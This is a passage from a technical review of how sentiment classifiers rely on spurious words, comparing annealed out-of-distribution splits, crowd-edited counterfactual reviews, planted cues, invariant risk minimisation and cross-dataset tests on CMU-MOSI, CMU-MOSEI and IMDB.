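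Some debiasing methods handle the two effects separately. MCIS, the method in *Towards Multimodal Sentiment Analysis Debiasing via Bias Purification* (2024), makes one counterfactual prediction to remove label bias and another to remove the bias from context words. CIDer also has a separate component for each effect. In its developers' example, the uncorrected model gives a positive clip an 87.1 per cent probability of being negative. Adjusting for class shares lowers that probability but leaves the answer negative, and subtracting the word-based prediction then makes it positive. Both effects seem to influence the prediction for that clip, but a single example can't show how much each contributes over a whole test set.

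### Few clips and fewer speakers

A model's accuracy on a test set is an estimate. If the accuracy is a on n independent clips, its standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n), and about two standard errors on either side give a 95 per cent confidence interval. The following table shows these intervals for Self-MM on the 2022 sets, under the negative/non-negative scheme.

| Test set | Clips | Accuracy | 95% interval |
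|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSI, IID | about 280 | 84.1% | 79.9 to 88.4% |
| CMU-MOSI, OOD | 400 | 76.7% | 72.6 to 80.8% |
| CMU-MOSEI, IID | 2,467 | 83.7% | 82.3 to 85.2% |
| CMU-MOSEI, OOD | 1,715 | 74.7% | 72.6 to 76.7% |

On CMU-MOSEI, accuracy falls by 9.0 points, with an interval of 6.5 to 11.6, so chance is not a plausible explanation. On CMU-MOSI, it falls by 7.4 points, but the interval runs from 1.5 to 13.4, so the weakness could be severe or trivial.

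Even that interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the clips as independent. A single CMU-MOSI video can supply up to 62 clips, according to *Towards Explainable Fusion and Balanced Learning in Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2025). If a model misreads a speaker's deadpan delivery in one clip, it is likely to misread many of that speaker's other clips too. Using different speakers for training and test does not solve this. *Learning Robust Heterogeneous Signal Features from Parallel Neural Network* (2018) separated the speakers in CMU-MOSI this way, and its 583 test clips still came from only 19 videos.

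The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of clips per video and ρ is the correlation between a model's successes on clips from the same video. Sun and colleagues' description implies that the 400 OOD clips came from 12 complete videos, which would average 33 clips each. A modest ρ of 0.05 would then multiply the variance by 2.6, and the interval for Self-MM's fall would run from a gain of 1.7 points to a loss of 16.6. But the clip counts suggest that the search moved single clips, in which case m would be around 5 and the correction would be small. So it isn't clear whether the fall on CMU-MOSI is statistically significant.

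Comparisons between two models on the same set are more precise, because both face the same easy and hard clips. McNemar's test, which Sun and colleagues used for GEAR, uses only the clips that exactly one model gets right, and checks whether they favour one model more than coin tosses would. Suppose one model is right on 312 of 400 clips and another on 300. Treated as separate samples, the two scores differ by only one standard error. But if the models disagree on just 24 clips, and the first is right on 18 of them, the p-value is about 0.014. If they disagree on 100 clips, and the first is right on 56, the p-value is about 0.23, although the scores are still 312 and 300.

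The test can therefore support a claim that GEAR beats another model on a given set, but not that a model does worse on OOD clips than on IID ones, because the 2022 sets share no clips that could be paired. It also treats clips from the same speaker as independent, and it doesn't show why one model does better than another.

### Controls

Several experiments could separate these explanations, each by holding one of the suspected causes fixed.

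| Control | Result that would favour spurious words | Result that would favour another cause |
|---|---|---|
| People label the clips in both sets | They do equally well on both | They do worse on the OOD set too |
| A model trains on data without the original word-label links | It does well on the OOD set | It also does badly there |
| The classes count equally in the score | The fall remains | The fall shrinks |
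| The search shifts only words judged neutral | The fall remains | The fall disappears |
| The search runs several times from different random starts | Every split gives a similar fall | The fall varies widely |

None of the three papers that introduced the OOD sets reports any of these. The scores for GEAR and its competitors are averaged over three training runs on a single split, so they capture variation in the model but not in the test set. It would be easy to average over five adversarial splits, as Søgaard and colleagues do.

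The easiest control is the class-weighted score, which is the average of a model's accuracies on the separate classes. It requires only the predictions that the researchers already had, with no new training or annotation. For the model in the worked example, the score is 77.5 per cent whatever the class shares, so no fall would appear. *Multi-task Learning for Multi-modal Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* already used a weighted accuracy on CMU-MOSEI in 2019 because the dataset's emotion classes are unbalanced. The F1 scores for GEAR and its competitors cannot act as this control because they weight each class by its size.

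Measuring human accuracy would take more work, but the five existing ratings of each CMU-MOSI clip might allow a first look. If the raters disagree more on the OOD clips than on the IID clips, the OOD clips are harder to judge.

A control model trained on clips that resemble the OOD set could do well there by learning the shifted links as new shortcuts, so it would be better to train it on data in which neutral words are uninformative. Chew and colleagues had such a control in their experiment with filtered Amazon reviews, where a model trained on unfiltered reviews did well on the test set that the biased model failed. The bias in training must therefore have caused almost all of the difference, since the reviews were not hard in themselves. No comparable result exists for the annealed sets.

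Restricting the search to neutral words would avoid the problem with "great" and "not", but someone would have to decide which words are neutral. The annotators in Wang and Culotta's study rarely disagreed, so a list for the few hundred most common words in CMU-MOSEI seems feasible. The search could still change the share of examples in each class, so those shares would need to be constrained too.

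*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) introduces a more general method, DISDE, which divides a fall in performance into three parts. One part comes from a larger share of examples that are hard but familiar from training, one from a changed relation between features and labels, and one from examples that were rare or absent in training. The paper tests the method on tabular data and images. For the sentiment sets, the size of each part would depend on the choice of features. The relation between single words and labels has changed by design, but the relation between whole transcripts and labels has changed much less, because every clip kept its label. With whole transcripts as the features, most of the fall would therefore have to count as hard or unfamiliar examples.

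### A test on existing held-out data

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, use ordinary held-out examples instead of a rebuilt test set. They take the examples that contain a given word and separate those with the label that the word usually accompanies in training from those with any other label. A model that uses the link between the word and its usual label should be more accurate on the first group, while a model that ignores it should be equally accurate on both.

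They use a permutation test to decide whether a difference could be luck. The test calculates how often a random distribution of the model's correct answers would favour the usual pairings at least as strongly. Suppose 20 held-out clips contain "movie", 14 negative and 6 positive, and a model is right on 13 of the negative clips and 2 of the positive ones. There are 15,504 ways to distribute 15 correct answers over 20 clips, and 216 of them put at least 13 in the negative group, so the p-value is 216/15,504, or about 0.014.

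Serrano and colleagues pooled the 50 words most strongly associated with each label, excluding stop words, so that one test covered the whole list. An example can belong to both groups if it contains words associated with different labels. They applied the test to SNLI, QNLI (judging whether a sentence answers a question) and QQP (judging whether two questions are duplicates). They chose such tasks because few people would argue that a single word should predict the answer. Yet in SNLI's training data, "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other examples.

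The test gave strong evidence of word bias in RoBERTa-large on SNLI and QQP, with p-values of at most 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ across three training runs on each dataset. On QNLI, where words and labels are less strongly linked, the three runs gave p-values of 0.0057, 0.024 and 0.053.

They then tried to remove the bias by weighting each training example so that thousands of words would be about equally common in every class. The weighting brought the words closer to balance in all three datasets. On QQP, for example, the average distance between a word's label shares and an even split fell from 0.154 to 0.047. Yet tests of models trained on the reweighted data still gave p-values of at most 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ on SNLI and 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ on QQP. The evidence of bias disappeared only on QNLI.

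Pretraining alone does not explain the bias, because smaller networks trained from scratch on the reweighted data were also biased. Serrano and colleagues write that reweighting raised these networks' p-values, but on QQP the p-value fell from about 10⁻⁶³⁸ to about 10⁻⁷⁶². Neither figure measures the size of the bias, since a p-value also depends on the number of examples.

Word pairs may be part of the explanation. In a random sample of 200 pairs per dataset, the reweighting that balanced single words across labels made the pairs less balanced. The average gap between a pair's label shares and those of the whole dataset rose from 0.059 to 0.122 on SNLI, and less steeply on the other two datasets. A model can then recover the old associations from the pairs. The same could happen in a balanced sentiment test, because the annealing search balances "horror" and "movie" separately but doesn't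 balance "horror movie". Serrano and colleagues similarly object to building a new test set and treating a lower score on it as evidence of bias, because they think the new set very probably has undetected biases of its own.

As with the OOD sets, unusual pairings in their test may be harder for reasons unrelated to bias. They suspect this of "favorite" in SNLI, which usually goes with the neutral label, because some of the exceptions may be poor-quality examples. The problem would be much worse in sentiment data, where a negative clip with "great" is hard for the reasons already given, so the test would have to use only words that carry no sentiment.

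The test would also have to account for the share of clips in each class. In CMU-MOSEI, most words occur mainly in non-negative clips, so the usual word-sentiment pairings would come mostly from the class on which models are probably more accurate. A model that is right on 90 per cent of non-negative clips and 65 per cent of negative ones would seem to rely on neutral words even if it ignored them all. Comparing clips with and without "movie" within a single class would avoid this problem. Nobody appears to have run such a test on CMU-MOSI or CMU-MOSEI, although it requires only a trained model's answers on the original test clips.

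## What do edited, injected and cross-dataset tests show?

An annealed split changes the links between thousands of words and labels at once, and its IID and OOD test sets contain different clips, so a fall in accuracy can have several causes. Researchers can also break the link between a word and a label by editing texts until the opposite label applies, planting a cue whose strength they choose, or training a model on one dataset and testing it on another.

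### Editing reviews until the label flips

Kaushik and colleagues started with 2,500 IMDB reviews, half of them positive, after excluding the longest fifth. They gave each review to two crowd workers, who had to revise it so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2 per cent because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. For 60 reviews they approved neither version, and for the rest they kept one at random. This left 2,440 pairs of original and revised reviews, with 1,707 for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

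The workers replaced "captivating" with "mind numbing", changed a rating from 3 stars to 8, and changed the description of an underground world from "fantastic" to "supposed to be" fantastic.

If workers reverse a review's sentiment but leave a neutral word in place, the word's correlation with sentiment (φ) changes sign. Suppose "horror" occurs in 60 negative and 40 positive reviews. After editing, it occurs in 40 negative and 60 positive ones, so the combined set has 100 of each. The edited reviews therefore serve as a shifted test set, and the combined reviews as balanced training data, without any search.

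The next table gives accuracy in per cent for five models. Each heading lists the training data, then the test data.

| Model | Original, original | Original, edited | Edited, original | Edited, edited | Combined, original | Combined, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 80.0 | 51.0 | 58.3 | 91.2 | 83.7 | 87.3 |
| Naive Bayes | 74.9 | 47.3 | 50.9 | 88.7 | 86.1 | 91.2 |
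| Recurrent network | 79.3 | 55.7 | 62.5 | 89.1 | 81.5 | 92.0 |
| ELMo | 81.9 | 66.7 | 63.8 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 92.0 |
| BERT | 87.4 | 82.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

The two simplest models, trained on original reviews, do about as well as guessing on the edited ones, while BERT loses only 5 points. Models trained on both kinds do well on both. The combined set is twice as large, so the fair comparison is with models trained on 3,400 original reviews, which score between 48.2 and 86.1 per cent on the edited ones. Compared with those models on original reviews, the support vector machine trained on the combined set scores 1.4 points lower and BERT 1.7 points lower, while the other three models score higher.

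The balance between edited and original reviews is easy to lose. When Kaushik and colleagues added the 1,707 edited reviews to 19,000 originals, the edited ones made up only about 8 per cent of the mixture, and naive Bayes's score on the edited test fell from 91.2 to 48.4 per cent. BERT still scored 93.9 per cent.

These results include a control for difficulty that the annealed sets lack. Every model trained on the combined data is more accurate on edited reviews than on original ones, so the edited reviews are not inherently harder. They may even be easier, perhaps because the workers expressed opinions more bluntly than the original reviewers did.

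Neutral words may not have caused the whole fall. When the support vector machine was trained on reviews without the passages the workers had altered, it scored 57.8 per cent on the original test. A classifier that used only the unaltered text would give a review and its edited version the same label. Because the edits reversed the correct labels, its accuracy would fall from 57.8 to about 42 per cent, or 16 points. The support vector machine trained on full reviews fell by 29 points. Some of the difference probably comes from sentiment words that the edits left in place. For example, a model that counts words will still treat "fantastic" as praise when it follows "supposed to be".

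It is also unclear exactly which word-sentiment correlations the editing breaks. When two workers edited the same review, both changed, on average, only 25.5 per cent of the word positions that at least one of them changed. The overlap was 41.6 per cent in the shortest reviews and 16.2 per cent in the longest. "Movie" and "film" were among the words that workers most often removed and most often inserted when they made positive reviews negative, presumably because they rewrote whole phrases.

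Since every edited review has an original, researchers can also count how often a model classifies both correctly. Kaushik and colleagues do not report this, but their accuracies put upper and lower bounds on it. BERT trained on the original reviews must get both right in 69.6 to 82.2 per cent of pairs, and the support vector machine in 31 to 51 per cent.

Contrast sets apply the same idea, but experts make the edits instead of crowd workers. For the IMDB contrast set, experts changed test reviews slightly to flip the label. *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (Schmaltz, 2019) reports that both the crowd workers' edits and the contrast sets contain annotation artifacts, which are patterns that come from how people wrote the changes.

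### Replacing the editors with a dictionary

Revising 2,500 reviews twice each by hand costs about $3,250 at 65 cents per revision, and takes more than 400 hours at five minutes per revision. Wang and Culotta (2020) generate edited training examples automatically in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*. They find genuine cues by matching similar contexts, much as in their earlier study, but accept a word only if its closest match with the opposite label has a similarity above 0.95. For example, "This was an amazing book" matches "This was a boring book". They then replace all such words in each training text with antonyms and reverse the label.

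In the Kindle reviews, "free" correlates with negative labels because reviewers often mention it when they complain about a free book. The method turns the negative sentence "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" into a positive one by changing "boring" to "interesting". If the method could do this for every sentence containing "free", the word would occur equally often in both classes.

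Wang and Culotta tested the method on long IMDB reviews, single IMDB sentences and single Kindle sentences, each with a human-edited counterpart. A classifier trained on the original data was 10 to 37 points less accurate on the edited versions. Adding the automatically generated examples to its training data raised its accuracy on those versions by 12 to 25 points. When people supplied the genuine cues, about 50 words were enough to match a model trained on Kaushik and colleagues' 1,707 edited reviews.

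Replacing words using a dictionary doesn't account for how a writer is using them. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hostile review that calls it amazing that the filmmakers had the guts to use the title "Wuthering Heights". The dictionary-based method changes "amazing" to "unimpressive" and labels the result positive, but the sentence is still hostile, so a classifier trained on it learns the wrong label.

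### Is another domain a better test?

Howard and colleagues object that minimal edits, by people or programs, produce unrealistic and monotonous text. In one of their examples, a minimal edit produces praise for a "loose collection of intelligible analogies". They instead use a language model adapted to reviews of the opposite sentiment to write a new sentence, which only has to mention the same things as the original, such as "movie" and "plot devices".

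Howard and colleagues compared freer rewrites with crowd workers' edits as additional training data for RoBERTa. The freer rewrites worked better on most tests with Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, but the crowd workers' edits worked better on test reviews that people had edited. Howard and colleagues suggest that the edits did better there because the training and test texts resemble each other. If so, a high score on edited reviews partly reflects training on similar text.

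Kaushik and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish edited reviews from original ones. BERT did so with 77.3 per cent accuracy and naive Bayes with 69.2 per cent, where guessing would give 50. A model trained on both kinds could therefore learn to treat them differently, becoming more accurate on edited reviews without changing how it classifies unedited ones.

But training on edited reviews also helps on text that nobody edited. Kaushik and colleagues tested their five models on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews. Models trained on a combination of original and edited reviews beat those trained on 3,400 original reviews in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was ELMo, which did 0.7 points worse on Amazon reviews. The average gain across all 15 comparisons was 7.1 points. Artifacts of the editing are unlikely to explain the gains on tweets.

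The gains may still have little to do with words like "horror", because the Amazon reviews covered beauty products, fashion, appliances, gift cards, magazines and software, where a film's genre rarely comes up. It seems more likely that the models learned more about sentiment words from reviews in which people had swapped those words and left the rest unchanged. That would be useful, but a test in another domain can't distinguish it from reduced reliance on neutral words.

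How serious the problem looks also depends on which of the two kinds of test you use. These are the accuracies of the models trained on 3,400 original reviews.

| Model | Original IMDB | Edited IMDB | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 85.1 | 54.3 | 74.7 | 61.2 | 81.8 |
| Naive Bayes | 82.4 | 48.2 | 66.9 | 64.6 | 77.5 |
| Recurrent network | 80.4 | 59.6 | 65.9 | 55.3 | 78.0 |
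| ELMo | 82.4 | 61.1 | 79.1 | 69.5 | 82.0 |
| BERT | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |

The edited reviews are, on average, the hardest of the four domains for the models, but they are the easiest for BERT. Testing a film-review classifier on tweets is therefore the better way to learn how it will do on them, while the edited reviews are more useful for finding out which parts of a review it responds to.

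### Planting a cue of known strength

BiasedSST is a version of SST-2 in which "so," precedes 95 per cent of the negative training sentences and 5 per cent of the positive ones. If the classes are equally large, φ for "so," is (0.95, 0.05). On such data, a classifier that labels sentences negative if they begin with "so," and positive otherwise is right 95 per cent of the time. That is better than the 92.4 per cent BERT reached on full SST-2 sentences in Liusie and colleagues' experiment, so training strongly favours using the cue.

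In a test set of 1,000 sentences with the same pattern, only 50 contradict the cue. It is therefore more useful to measure accuracy separately for each combination of label and cue. This classifier scores 100 per cent on two of these groups and zero on the other two. Each zero-scoring group has only 25 sentences, too few to measure a less extreme model's accuracy precisely, but researchers can easily add the cue to more test sentences.

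Tests on Amazon and Yelp reviews use a stop word as the cue and vary how often it agrees with the label, from 90 per cent down to 10. If a model's accuracy is a on reviews where the cue agrees with the label and d on those where it doesn't, then its accuracy at an agreement rate of ρ is

accuracy(ρ) = ρa + (1 − ρ)d

This is a straight line with slope a − d. A model that scores 95 per cent on agreeing reviews and 75 on the others would get 93 per cent at ρ = 0.9, 85 at ρ = 0.5 and 77 at ρ = 0.1. A model that ignores the word would have a flat line if the reviews were otherwise equally difficult. Planting the word makes it easy to match difficulty, because the same review can appear with and without it. An annealed split can't do this, because its clips keep their words and labels.

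Tests with planted cues are narrower than tests with edited reviews. They show only whether a model will learn a cue of that kind and strength when the training data contains it. The "So," planted at the start of sentences in BiasedSST is easy to detect and unusually reliable. Natural cues are usually weaker, and the planted actors' names did much less harm when they matched the label only 80 per cent of the time. A model that fails on BiasedSST might therefore make little use of the cues in the original SST-2.

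### Three causal routes to a cue

Grunenwald and colleagues tested whether the origin of a cue affects how well training can suppress it. They compared standard training with invariant risk minimisation, which requires training data from at least two environments, such as different sources or topics. It minimises

Σ ( Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ), evaluated at w = 1

The sum is over the environments e. Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, Φ gives the model's scores, and w is a number that multiplies them. The second term is large when scaling the scores up or down would noticeably reduce the loss in one environment, and λ sets the weight of this term.

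A planted word might match one of two equally common labels 70 per cent of the time in one environment and 90 per cent in the other. On its own, the word should add ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, to the score in the first environment and ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, in the second. No single weight fits both, so the penalty pushes the weight towards zero. A word that is equally reliable in both environments can keep its weight.

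Their main experiments predict whether readers found a book review helpful, the topic of a news article, and whether a plot description belongs to a thriller or a romance. None of these is sentiment classification. Each cue follows one of three routes:

- In the label-generated route, the label determines a planted word, such as "pine" or "ash" for the two film genres, which the researchers insert before function words like "the". It matches the label 70 per cent of the time in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other, and never at test.
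- In the confounding route, a hidden variable influences both the label and the planted word. The word misrepresents that variable in 1 per cent of cases in one environment and 10 per cent in the other, and always at test.
- The selection route plants nothing. The researchers choose examples so that a feature already in the data, such as a text's length or a review's star rating, fits the label in 70 or 90 per cent of the training examples and in none of the test examples.

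Each cell gives OOD accuracy in per cent, first for standard training and then for invariant risk minimisation.

| Route | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7, 67.2 | 41.7, 79.8 | 14.7, 72.8 |
| Confounding | 50.1, 63.8 | 24.4, 69.9 | 62.2, 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4, 72.1 | 75.6, 83.6 | 20.9, 70.1 |

Invariant risk minimisation does better in all nine cases, with average gains of 51 points for label-generated cues, 22 for confounding and 25 for selection. Grunenwald and colleagues conclude that the origin of a cue matters less than whether its strength differs between the training environments.

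The size of the gains depends partly on the experimental design. In the label-generated experiments, the researchers reversed or changed 20 per cent of the training labels before planting the words, so that the genuine evidence in the text would not dominate. The planted word then matched the training label about as often as the text did. At test time the word always pointed to a wrong class, so a model that relied on it could easily do worse than guessing.

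The confounding result is the least secure. In an appendix table of OOD accuracy for four values of λ, standard training beats invariant risk minimisation under confounding on every dataset, at every noise level and for every λ. Yet Grunenwald and colleagues write that invariant risk minimisation did consistently better in the search over λ, and they do not explain the discrepancy. They also chose λ = 100 because it gave good OOD accuracy, a practice that Teney and colleagues criticised in visual question answering.

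They did test sentiment in one further experiment, which used the planted-actor procedure on IMDB. They inserted either Morgan Freeman's name as a positive cue or Adam Sandler's as a negative one into 5 per cent of the training reviews. The name matched the label every time in one environment and 85 per cent of the time in the other. The next table gives accuracy on three versions of the same test reviews, and on all three together.

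| Test reviews | Standard training | Invariant risk minimisation, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Name matches the label | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Name contradicts the label | 57.4 | 67.1 |
| All versions | 73.9 | 70.4 |

Standard training has the better overall score, although its accuracy depends much more on the name. Its gains on matching names make up for most of its losses on contradicting ones. Any OOD test that mixes the two kinds of example could hide this dependence. The 2022 annealed sets may well mix them, because their search does not account for the direction of each shift.

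With λ = 100, Freeman's name in negative reviews still lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, but Sandler's name in positive reviews raised it by 5.1, so the average for contradicting names understates the model's sensitivity to names. A weaker penalty, λ = 10, gave slightly higher overall accuracy than standard training (74.5 per cent) but reduced the average accuracy loss from contradicting names by only about a fifth.

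All these experiments kept the language model (DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT) fixed and trained only a final layer. Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over when the whole model is trained. Applying the method to CMU-MOSEI would also require dividing the training clips into environments that differ in how "movie" is linked to sentiment.

### From MOSI to MOSEI and back

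CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI use the same rating scale, so a model can be trained on one and tested on the other without anyone editing or selecting clips. *Towards Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition under Missing Modalities and Distribution Shifts* reports such tests for seven models, which also appear in its results for the rebuilt OOD sets of 2025. The table compares their two-class accuracy, with arrows pointing from the training dataset to the test dataset.

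| Model | Rebuilt MOSI | Rebuilt MOSEI | MOSI → MOSEI | MOSEI → MOSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDer | 78.1 | 78.7 | 82.7 | 84.4 |
| LNLN | 77.1 | 76.8 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| GLoMo | 76.0 | 73.8 | 81.4 | 80.7 |
| EMT-DLFR | 74.8 | 71.2 | 78.9 | 81.7 |
| DiCMoR | 74.5 | 73.8 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| CLUE | 73.7 | 73.0 | 76.4 | 83.0 |
| GEAR | 71.6 | 69.8 | 79.8 | 78.3 |
| Average | 75.1 | 73.9 | 80.0 | 81.5 |

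Every model scores higher on the dataset it wasn't trained on than on the rebuilt version of either dataset. Models trained on CMU-MOSI's roughly 1,300 clips, mostly film reviews, average 80.0 per cent on CMU-MOSEI, which covers varied topics. The same designs trained on more than 16,000 CMU-MOSEI clips average only 73.9 per cent on its rebuilt test set. Models trained on the other dataset score an average of 2.9 points lower on CMU-MOSI, and 4.5 points lower on CMU-MOSEI, than models trained and tested on the same dataset.

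The comparison is not exact, because the transfer tests use word-aligned data and versions of the datasets that other researchers had re-split to make the features compatible. But the difference between aligned and unaligned data is too small to explain the result, since it changes these models' accuracy by at most 2.2 points on the ordinary CMU-MOSEI test.

So the rebuilt sets are a harder test than an actual change of speakers and topics, at least between these two datasets. Models could rely on spurious words just as much and still show a smaller fall in transfer, because transfer breaks only the correlations that differ between the datasets. Jiang and colleagues give "also" as an example of a word that leans positive in CMU-MOSI. If speakers in CMU-MOSEI also tend to say it when they add another point of praise, a model can rely on the word in both datasets without losing accuracy. Changing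 datasets also changes the topics, the training set size and the class proportions, so the cause of any fall is unclear.

Jiang and colleagues tested MMCI in the same way, in what they call a naturally occurring OOD setting. MMCI had the highest accuracy in both directions. It beat SuCI, a method for removing speaker-related bias, by 0.9 and 1.3 points, but SuCI's results come from another paper, so small differences in set-up could account for these margins.

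### Comparing the designs

| Design | Is the text natural? | Is the broken link known? | Is difficulty constant? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits by crowd workers | Partly | Partly, since workers change different words | Not quite, as edited reviews seem easier | About $0.65 and five minutes per revision |
| Expert contrast sets | Partly | Partly | Not guaranteed | Experts' time |
| Automatic antonyms | Often not | Mostly, since the program records each swap | No, and some labels are wrong | Little beyond computing |
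| Planted words | Except for the cue | Yes | Yes, if the same texts appear with and without it | Very little |
| Selection by a known feature | Yes | Yes | No | Enough examples that contradict the cue |
| Another dataset | Yes | No | No | A second set with compatible labels |
| Annealed split | Yes | Partly, since all words shift together | No | Computing time |

Researchers have evaluated few models on more than one kind of test. For those models, the different kinds of test agree mainly on which one is best. BERT ranks first on all five of Kaushik and colleagues' tests, but the order of the other models varies. The clearest example is the recurrent network, which ranks third on edited reviews and last on Amazon reviews and tweets.

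Five models form ten pairs, so the three other domains provide 30 pairwise comparisons. The model that does better in the other domain also scores higher on the edited IMDB test in 24 of them, and on the original IMDB test in 22, with three more tied. On this small sample, edited reviews are hardly better than ordinary ones at predicting which of two models will do better in other domains.

CIDer scores best in all four columns of the MOSI and MOSEI comparison, but that comparison comes from the paper that introduced CIDer. The two rebuilt sets rank 18 of the 21 pairs of models in the same order. The rebuilt CMU-MOSI set matches the transfer test trained on CMU-MOSI for 16 pairs, and the rebuilt CMU-MOSEI set matches the one trained on CMU-MOSEI for 15. The two transfer tests match each other for only 11 pairs, or 5 of 15 when CIDer is excluded.

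CLUE accounts for much of that disagreement. It ranks second when trained on CMU-MOSEI and tested on CMU-MOSI, and last when the datasets are swapped. Many of the remaining differences are one or two points (about 7 to 14 clips on CMU-MOSI), so chance could reverse several of them.
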